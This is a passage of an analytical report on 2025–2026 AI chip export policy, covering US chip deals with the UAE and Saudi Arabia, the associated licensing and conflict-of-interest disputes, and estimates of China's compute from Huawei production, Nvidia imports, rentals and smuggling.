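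None of these official announcements gave the number of chips the UAE could import. Sources cited by Hawkins and colleagues described a draft under which the country could buy 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year through 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the UAE. TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, gives 2030 as a possible end date. Before the tour, the American plan had at one point been for about 100,000 chips a year, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

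### What each side owed the other

Under its AI agreement with Washington, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. NDTV reports that the UAE would also invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received.

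In return, the United States offered to approve exports. The offer was valuable to the UAE, but BIS still had to license each sale of AI chips to the Gulf under the October 2023 rule.

Little of the exchange was binding. Fudzilla calls the May framework with the UAE nonbinding, and when Chavez reviewed the deals in October, the two governments had not yet agreed on detailed security conditions or how to enforce them. Stargate UAE had no equivalent of Microsoft's 2024 assurance agreement with G42, which had set up a joint compliance committee. Chavez found no public security agreement for either of Humain's two projects. The commercial arrangements were also provisional. Cisco had joined Stargate UAE through a memorandum of understanding, and in May the partners had not finalised anything beyond the first 200 megawatts, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data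 center*.

The investment totals are hard to take literally. The UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge averages $140 billion a year over ten years, but its total direct investment in the United States was $35 billion in 2023. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion, compared with $9.5 billion of existing direct investment. The official figures for direct investment leave out most of the shares and bonds that sovereign funds hold, so both countries already had more invested than these figures show. But the White House's list of Saudi deals includes purchases of American exports, such as gas turbines, airliners and almost $142 billion of arms, which are not investments. By October, the UAE had not broken its pledge down into projects.

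Dollar-for-dollar matching is a smaller commitment than the headline pledge and easier to check. Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, but at an assumed $40,000 a chip, 500,000 chips a year would cost $20 billion. Matching that would take a seventh of the yearly amount pledged.

### Why the chips were slow to come

By July, some Trump administration officials were holding up the agreed chip sale because they feared that the chips or their computing power would reach China, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in investingLive's *Trump officials holding up efforts to finalize agreement* (2025). They wanted the UAE to accept revised terms. G42's share worried them most, but excluding the company would have offended Emirati leaders, who had built their AI plans around it.

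A few weeks after the tour, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if an approved American company ran the data centre and the same or another approved American company ran the cloud. Those conditions also left little room for G42, which wanted to own and run some of its chips itself. G42 argued that its controls against diversion exceeded what the licences required, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

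Money was the other obstacle. In early October, investingLive's *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025) relayed a report that Lutnick would not approve the chips until the UAE finalised its investment commitments. About a week later, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licences under the deal, for chips worth several billion dollars. An American official said the licences followed concrete Emirati plans for matching investment. They all went to American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle, and none went to G42.

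Two separate demands were delaying the shipments. Officials concerned about security thought the May agreement included too little about China, and some also thought the United States had received too little in return for increasing the number of chips from 100,000 to 500,000 a year. Lutnick was pressing for the investment to arrive. Emirati money could satisfy his demand, but it would not show who would use the chips.

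### The November authorisation

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and Humain themselves. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that "both companies" may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 together. The first reading is more likely. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) adopts it, as does Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which equates the approval with a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The word "equivalent" suggests that the limit applies to computing power, so a company could presumably use part of its allowance for other models or other manufacturers' chips.

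The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It said that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may have been unsettled when it announced the decision. Chavez had expected licences for the Gulf to exclude Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs and give American inspectors access. It is not publicly known whether the November licences included all of these conditions.

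G42 (2025) said its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips, and that BIS and the Commerce Department had approved the system under their guidelines. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised that the company would keep matching in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. The Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements so that companies would know what they had to meet. Publication would also have let outsiders judge how strict the requirements were.

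The approval was large by the standards of earlier rules. A GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, so its TPP is 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, or 3.8 times that of an H100. Then

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP,

which is equal to about 133,000 H100s. That was 2.7 times the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit for the whole of the UAE through 2027. But it was only about two-fifths of what G42 might have imported as a validated end user, though the company would have had to meet that rule's strict published conditions.

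### From megawatts to chips

Governments and companies announced some of these projects in chips and others in megawatts, so comparing them needs a conversion. Just Security's figure of 100 megawatts for 35,000 chips gives

100,000 kilowatts ÷ 35,000 = about 2.9 kilowatts a chip.

The GB300 itself draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. The rest goes to the ordinary processors and network equipment around it, and to cooling. At this rate, 1 gigawatt can power about 350,000 chips, and the full 5-gigawatt campus about 1.75 million.

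Other sources convert chips to power differently. The Middle East Institute counts about 500,000 chips to a gigawatt, or 2 kilowatts each, which is plausible if it leaves out most of the cooling. Chavez puts around 100,000 GB300s in the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, or 10 kilowatts each, which is far too much. At 2.9 kilowatts each, they would use closer to 290 megawatts. NVIDIA's plan for Humain puts several hundred thousand chips in 500 megawatts, which is a little high, since at the same rate that much power would supply about 175,000.

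The table compares the announced figures with the licences the administration had granted by the end of 2025. The figure of 600,000 chips for Humain comes from a company press release that Just Security cites.

| Buyer or site | Announced | Converted at 2.9 kW a chip | Licensed by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | 290 MW a year | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 chips a year | 1.1 GW a year | Several billion dollars' worth; number not public |
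| Humain | 600,000 chips over three years | 1.7 GW | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 200 MW | 70,000 chips | Draws on the UAE licences above |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 GW | 350,000 chips | Draws on the UAE licences above |
| Abu Dhabi campus, complete | 5 GW | 1.75 million chips | Draws on the UAE licences above |

G42 had approval for about a third of one year's planned allocation, and Humain for 6% of its three-year total. Humain's longer-term goal of 6.6 gigawatts would take about 2.3 million chips.

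The pace of data-centre construction also held the projects back. If the UAE had received 500,000 chips a year from 2025 through 2027, it would have needed 4.3 gigawatts of working data centres by the end of 2027. In October 2025, G42's data-centre company, Khazna, was building only the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, according to G42 (2025). That stage has room for about 70,000 chips. Even with every licence, the UAE could not have switched on 500,000 chips at the campus in the first year.

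Deliveries were slower still. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips (the family that includes the GB300) in December 2025. Just Security found that G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by early July 2026, shortly before BIS removed most licence requirements for approved Emirati buyers.

### Who gains from the bargain

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI who helped negotiate the Emirati deal, saw it as part of a contest for customers. He wrote in May 2025 that American companies still had the best technology, but "we are no longer the only game in town". A country that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips also trains its engineers on Nvidia's software and signs contracts with American cloud companies, which makes a later move to Huawei expensive. The Middle East Institute expects countries in Africa and South Asia to copy the arrangement if it works in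 the Gulf.

The United States would get capital as well as customers. American AI companies were looking for investors who could pay for many gigawatts of data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", under which Emirati money will also go into Stargate sites in the United States.

Sacks claimed that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", while Biden's had pushed countries towards China. The second claim is hard to reconcile with G42's break with Huawei, which happened while Biden was president. Huawei also had little to sell. In mid-2025 it was offering Emirati customers a few thousand Ascend 910Bs, an older model, and had found little interest. Sacks saw this as a reason to sign up the Gulf quickly, before Huawei improved. Some of his colleagues concluded that Washington could wait for better terms. The evidence from 2025 favours his colleagues,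 because no other country could have supplied even the first 35,000 chips. But Huawei also offered remote access to more advanced systems in China, so it could compete for some Gulf customers without exporting its best hardware.

The most common objection to the deals was that China would benefit from the chips, because someone could smuggle them out of the Gulf or a Chinese company could rent them there. Sacks called fears of diversion badly exaggerated, and he had a point about smuggling, because GB300s normally come in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, and an inspector can count them. Renting is harder to police, because a customer may use an intermediary or hide who owns it. In May, Hawkins and colleagues could not establish whether the administration would stop Chinese developers from training models in Emirati data centres. The campus agreement promised better checks on customers,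 and American companies were to run most of the chips. The risk was greater at sites that G42 or Humain would run themselves, where Washington depended on the unpublished licence conditions.

Another worry was that the United States would lose its leverage once the chips had arrived. In an example Chavez gives, an operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then gradually adds a few thousand more, extra cooling and another building. Each change looks minor, but together they make the site much larger than anything American officials have reviewed. If officials then discover a problem, their main remedy is to revoke licences, which would also hurt the American companies on the site. Gulf investment could make officials even more reluctant to do this, because American AI developers that rely on the money have an interest in keeping Gulf governments happy.

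Supporters could answer that Washington was releasing the chips in small batches, which gave a buyer waiting for the next batch a strong reason to comply. That was true throughout 2025, and the slow licensing that frustrated Emirati officials was also the administration's best means of enforcement. But Lutnick used part of this leverage to speed up investment, which left less for the security conditions his colleagues wanted.

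Critics also objected to placing so much computing power under governments that their citizens cannot vote out. Aschenbrenner's 2024 warning about theft and seizure applied here, because Stargate UAE was to be as large as the biggest training clusters he expected around 2026. In their announcement, the partners emphasized running models for users in the region but did not rule out training there. Other American officials worried about the Gulf states' human-rights records, since the same chips can be used for mass surveillance.

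OpenAI describes its partnerships abroad as "rooted in democratic values", which is hard to square with a deal with an absolute monarchy. Chavez argues more carefully that American operators, audits and access rules could carry some American standards into countries that would not otherwise adopt them. This argument is most convincing for Stargate UAE, where OpenAI and Oracle are to run the machines, and least convincing for Humain's own data centres. Even in Abu Dhabi, though, the Emirati side owns the land, buildings and power supply. Chavez concedes that without clear legal terms, the host's control over the site could override American influence, whatever the partners intended.

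### The World Liberty Financial stake

In early 2026 the argument over the chips expanded to include the Trump family's business interests. The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 January that Aryam Investment 1, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, had secretly agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment* (2026) reports that the buyer paid half at once, of which $187 million went to entities the Trump family controls and at least $31 million to entities tied to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

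Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* links the purchase to ten later decisions that favoured the UAE, including the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the plan for 500,000 chips a year and the November authorisation. It also notes that Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board after the purchase. In May 2025, two weeks before the campus agreement, the company announced that MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, would use World Liberty's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The senators say that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but do not claim to have proved one.

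World Liberty confirmed the investment but told CNN that neither Trump nor Witkoff had any part in it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that claims of a link to the chip decisions were "100% false". A White House spokesperson said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. Trump said he had not known about the investment.

No public document shows that anyone traded chips for the stake. The administration had other reasons to want the deal, and G42 waited ten months after the purchase for a licence that covered a fraction of what it requested. These facts are evidence against a bribe, but a conflict of interest does not require one. Tahnoon was seeking chips from the American government while his money was going to the president's family, and Congress and the public learned of the stake only after the government had approved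 the first exports to G42. The trust does not remove the conflict, because the family still profits. IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reported the senators' accusations in June. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the timing of the investment and the chip approvals was again under scrutiny in late November.

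## 2025 to 2026: how China gets compute under the controls

While Gulf governments negotiated for Nvidia's newest chips in 2025, Chinese developers had to manage with older or weaker ones. In January DeepSeek showed how much they could do with these chips by releasing R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers and that came close to the best American models. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors questioned whether AI would need so many expensive chips.

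### DeepSeek's training bill

DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, a model from the month before, and most of the surprise was about V3's cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the Nvidia chip with slowed connections that Chinese companies could buy without a licence until October 2023. The bill came to

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million,

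where $2 is an assumed price for renting one H800 for an hour. On 2,048 chips that is about 57 days of work. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the additional cost of R1 at $294,000.

V3 was cheap mainly because of its design. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many parts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and the amount of arithmetic depends on the smaller number. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them, which made up for most of the connection speed the H800 had lost.

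Some people doubted DeepSeek's figure for V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked it against standard formulas for training cost, which predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of V3's size, within about 10% of what DeepSeek reported. That makes the figure believable for the one successful training run it covers, but DeepSeek's own report states that it excludes earlier research and test runs. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that a final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs, which would bring V3 to $28 million or more, before salaries. Buying the chips would cost perhaps another $60 million, at an assumed $30,000 each.

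Both opponents and supporters of the export controls cited DeepSeek as evidence. Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable American model, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and used better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing near-frontier models. But the same paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who supports the controls, argued that training costs fall every year for everyone, and that a developer with more chips can copy DeepSeek's methods and get further with them.

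V3 is fairly weak evidence about the rules in force when it came out, because its chips were legal when Nvidia sold them. The same is true of other Chinese models from this period. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and 512 for MiniMax-M1. V3 did confirm that the 2022 rule's limit on connection speed had achieved little. The controls of October 2023 would start to matter as developers needed to replace their aging H800s.

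### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Chinese chips were the obvious replacement, and Huawei makes most of them. Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This measure leaves out memory, connections between chips and software, so it tends to overstate how well Huawei's chips perform.

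Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its median estimate breaks the chips down by the memory they use.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---:|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth stacks, stockpiled or smuggled |
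| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth stacks |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth stacks |

Both versions of the 950 are about half as fast as an H100, so the 1.07 million of them are equal to about 540,000 H100s. The 910Cs bring the total to 880,000. Nvidia's output for the year is equal to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. That is higher than IFP's 2025 forecast that China's output would be 1–2% of America's in 2026.

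The processors themselves are no longer the main obstacle. In what it called a conservative estimate, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Each wafer holds about 140 pieces of silicon of the size used in the 950, and each 950 needs two. Even if 60% of the pieces were defective, Huawei would need only about 38,000 wafers for the whole year's 950s, less than one month of SMIC's estimated capacity.

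Huawei also needs that capacity for its phone chips, and it shares the capacity with rivals such as Cambricon. Cambricon, a Beijing company, shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025 and, according to Tom's Hardware, was aiming for 500,000 in 2026. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan's analysts, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for chips made at TSMC.

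High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American ban of December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled stacks and on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which is only starting to make high-bandwidth memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei is trying to get around the shortage with the 950PR, which does without high-bandwidth stacks and specialises in reading a user's prompt. Reading a prompt needs a lot of arithmetic but less data from memory than writing the answer does.

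Even the small Chinese supply in these estimates may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping such memory under its own name without saying who made it.

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar. At Huawei's new price, the B300 would offer more than six times as much, though its own price may have risen too.

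Most analysts therefore expect the gap to last. Epoch AI estimates that in an optimistic case, with China making far more memory than today, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. The gap is very large, but some of its best-known descriptions exaggerate it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that wants to keep the controls, claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's numbers, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's.

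### How many Ascends replace one Nvidia chip

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips into one machine, whereas Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. A larger system, the SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 and is planned to connect 8,192. At that size Huawei can no longer connect every pair of chips at full speed, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

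In July 2026 someone leaked a transcript of Liang Wenfeng answering investors' questions. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips and that they did the work of 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Cunningham tested this ratio and found that it depends on the task:

- about 2 Ascends to one GB300 for memory size and speed;
- 3 to 5 for raw calculation and for running a finished model;
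- 8 to 10 for training a frontier model.

Training is so much worse because one slow or broken machine holds up all the others. Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' theoretical speed in a well-tuned training run, before counting time lost to failures. Running a model is easier to split into separate jobs. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends could handle DeepSeek's current customers and much of the training that follows a model's main run.

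The software for Chinese chips is also weaker. Epoch AI describes the programming tools as unstable and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

A year later Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, got through one. It said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. LongCat is another mixture-of-experts model and uses about 48 billion parameters per token. A common rule of thumb multiplies that by six and by the number of training tokens:

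6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

Cunningham calculates that 50,000 older Ascend chips could do this in about 33 days and considers Meituan's account technically plausible, though outsiders cannot confirm it. LongCat performs at about the level of the smaller, cheaper American models.

Training Kimi K3, a much stronger model from Moonshot, took roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations if it used as much text as LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days for this (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s could do it in five. Huawei can probably make enough chips for one such training run, but supplying several companies that all want to experiment, train and serve customers at once is much harder.

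The largest Ascend site that outsiders have measured is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which is in Tennessee.

### The H20, the H200 and Beijing's import block

China could legally buy some American chips for most of this period. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of them before the US began requiring a licence in April 2025. Together, these chips were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. An H20 has 15% of an H100's speed, so China imported nearly 1.5 million H20s at about $12,000 each.

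Washington allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China again in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing had begun to discourage Chinese companies from buying them. Chinese regulators said they worried that the chips contained hidden ways to track or disable them, which Nvidia denied.

In December 2025 President Trump offered China the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's processing performance. The US government would receive 25% of each sale. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports, so the government required the chips to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China and charged a 25% tariff when they entered. By May 2026 American officials had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, for up to 100,000 chips each.

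For months afterward, almost no purchases went through, because each one also needed approval from China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

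Beijing relaxed its restrictions on buying H200s slightly in July. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that it would let selected companies buy limited numbers, and that analysts saw this as a way to ease a shortage of training capacity while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators wanted most of the remaining chips kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. By November about 600,000 were in storage there, and at 700 watts each they would draw 420 megawatts before cooling.

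Even 10,000 H200s are useful to a good developer. At 35% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, they could complete a final training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 80 days. But this was a small trade compared with what Washington had licensed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had issued new export rules the day before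 the announcement, and that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Any of these events might explain the decision, as might Beijing's refusal to let in 600,000 chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's production estimates roughly support that claim. Beijing ultimately did more to limit the sale than any American rule, although opponents had expected that only Washington could prevent it.

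### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Renting can give them access to Nvidia's newest chips, which no licence for China has covered. American rules generally allowed such rentals, except for buyers on sanctions lists and certain military and other uses, until Washington moved to restrict them in late 2026.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. American cloud companies hold about 16 million, and the upper figure is the most that could be left for Chinese customers after American developers take their share, so the true amount is probably far lower. Even the low end would be about three-quarters of Huawei's output for 2026.

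ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot enforce its existing policy without this information, and that cloud companies should have to identify their customers, as banks do. That seems right, because a limit on chips sold to China means less if a Chinese developer can rent better ones in Malaysia, and officials cannot tell whether such rentals are a minor source of China's compute or the main one.

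### Estimates of diverted chips

Smuggled chips are hard to count, but Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI adjusts this total for false or exaggerated claims and for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000.

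The agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, since both halves use journalists' reports. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. One is an indictment of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion worth of servers, and the other concerns the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts had not ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published.

Earlier estimates overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the figure for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. A ChinaTalk analyst estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s through 2025. Customs records also suggest that the trade is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

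### China's share of the world's compute

The table summarizes the four sources. The rows cannot be added into a total because they cover different periods and partly overlap. The overlap arises because Huawei's output includes chips with smuggled memory.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Huawei's own chips | 880,000 | made in 2026 |
| H20s | 220,000 | imported up to April 2025 |
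| H200s sold by Nvidia | about 80,000 | August to October 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million | in use; true figure unknown |
| Diverted chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | up to the end of 2025 |

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises this to 8 or 9%, with a range of about 7% to 13%. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and put China's share at about 10% and the United States' at 72%. None of these figures includes capacity that Chinese developers rent abroad.

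### State money and the AI Plus plan

Beijing has tried to increase the Chinese share of this supply with money and guaranteed customers. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), more than the first two combined. In January 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan AI fund (about $8 billion). These sums are large for start-ups and equipment makers but small for data centres, since the whole AI fund would pay for little more than one project like Horinger.

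The guaranteed customers may matter more. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and some local governments offered cheap electricity to sites that did. Analysts now expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). That share mostly reflects Nvidia's absence. The market is short of chips, so buyers may not get all they need.

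Chinese chip companies have also raised money on the stock market. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025. CXMT followed in the summer of 2026, and its shares rose nearly 500% on the first day. ByteDance then signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company, according to Cunningham. Investors' money can help CXMT build more factories, but it isn't enough to get the foreign equipment that Washington restricts.

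Chinese AI companies need outside money because they earn little. Epoch AI estimates that the six largest have about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American developers can pay for part of their next data centre from sales, while Chinese ones depend more on investors or a rich parent company such as Alibaba.

The Chinese government's main plan for using AI is AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents among people and companies by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation.

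The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 repeats AI Plus and strongly emphasizes self-sufficiency. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, adopted in October 2025, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in a few key technologies, starting with chips.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the difference in compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's best V4 model with American models on standard reasoning tests and estimates that it is about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The gap is smaller on some tasks, such as working with very long texts, and larger on broad knowledge.

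That is a developer's estimate of its own model from the first half of the year. The situation was similar in December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best models overall were still closed American ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading Chinese models were some months behind. Alibaba claimed in November that its closed model Qwen4-Max could rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

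China has about a tenth of the world's compute and the United States has 72%, yet China has stayed within months of the United States in AI. One reason is that following takes less compute than leading, because a developer that knows what works can skip the failed experiments. It can also train on the answers of a better model, and in January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. Mixture-of-experts designs have cut the arithmetic needed for a given level of ability. Chinese developers have also kept their Nvidia chips for the work that needs them most, and rented capacity may give them considerably more compute than the national figures show.

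Benchmarks may also understate the American lead over China. They compare released models, so they miss anything that American developers have kept for internal use. They also don't measure how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, which are the things a chip shortage limits most. If AI systems take over more of the work of improving AI, the number of experiments will matter more, and the gap could grow.

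### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States start a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The commission assumed that China was also racing to build AGI. Many China specialists think that Beijing mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and cares much less about who builds the first AGI.

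Chinese companies are interested in AGI. DeepSeek has called AGI its goal from the start, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* opens by presenting its work as part of the path towards AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the group's primary objective. That same week, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

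The evidence about the government's aims is weaker. The 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI theory by 2030, and the Politburo mentioned general AI in April 2023. But the Chinese term it used can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and so soon after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo might have meant the second. When the Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed practical applications and independence from foreign technology. The AI Plus targets are based on user numbers, and China could meet them with today's models.

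The H200 is the best test so far of how Beijing sees AGI, because Beijing had to choose. If it expected AGI within two or three years and thought the first country to get it would dominate the rest, it would want every good chip it could buy. But it left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, more than seven times the capacity of Horinger, and spread the first deliveries among several companies instead of giving them all to the strongest developer.

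The H200 decision also fits a race for AGI on a longer timeline. If AGI is ten years away, a country that depends on Nvidia could lose its supply at the decisive moment, so it makes sense to protect Huawei's market now and accept slower progress for a while. The decision is hard to reconcile only with the idea that Beijing expects AGI soon and has organised the country around getting it first. The partial opening in July 2026 also shows that officials care about frontier training at least enough to make exceptions.

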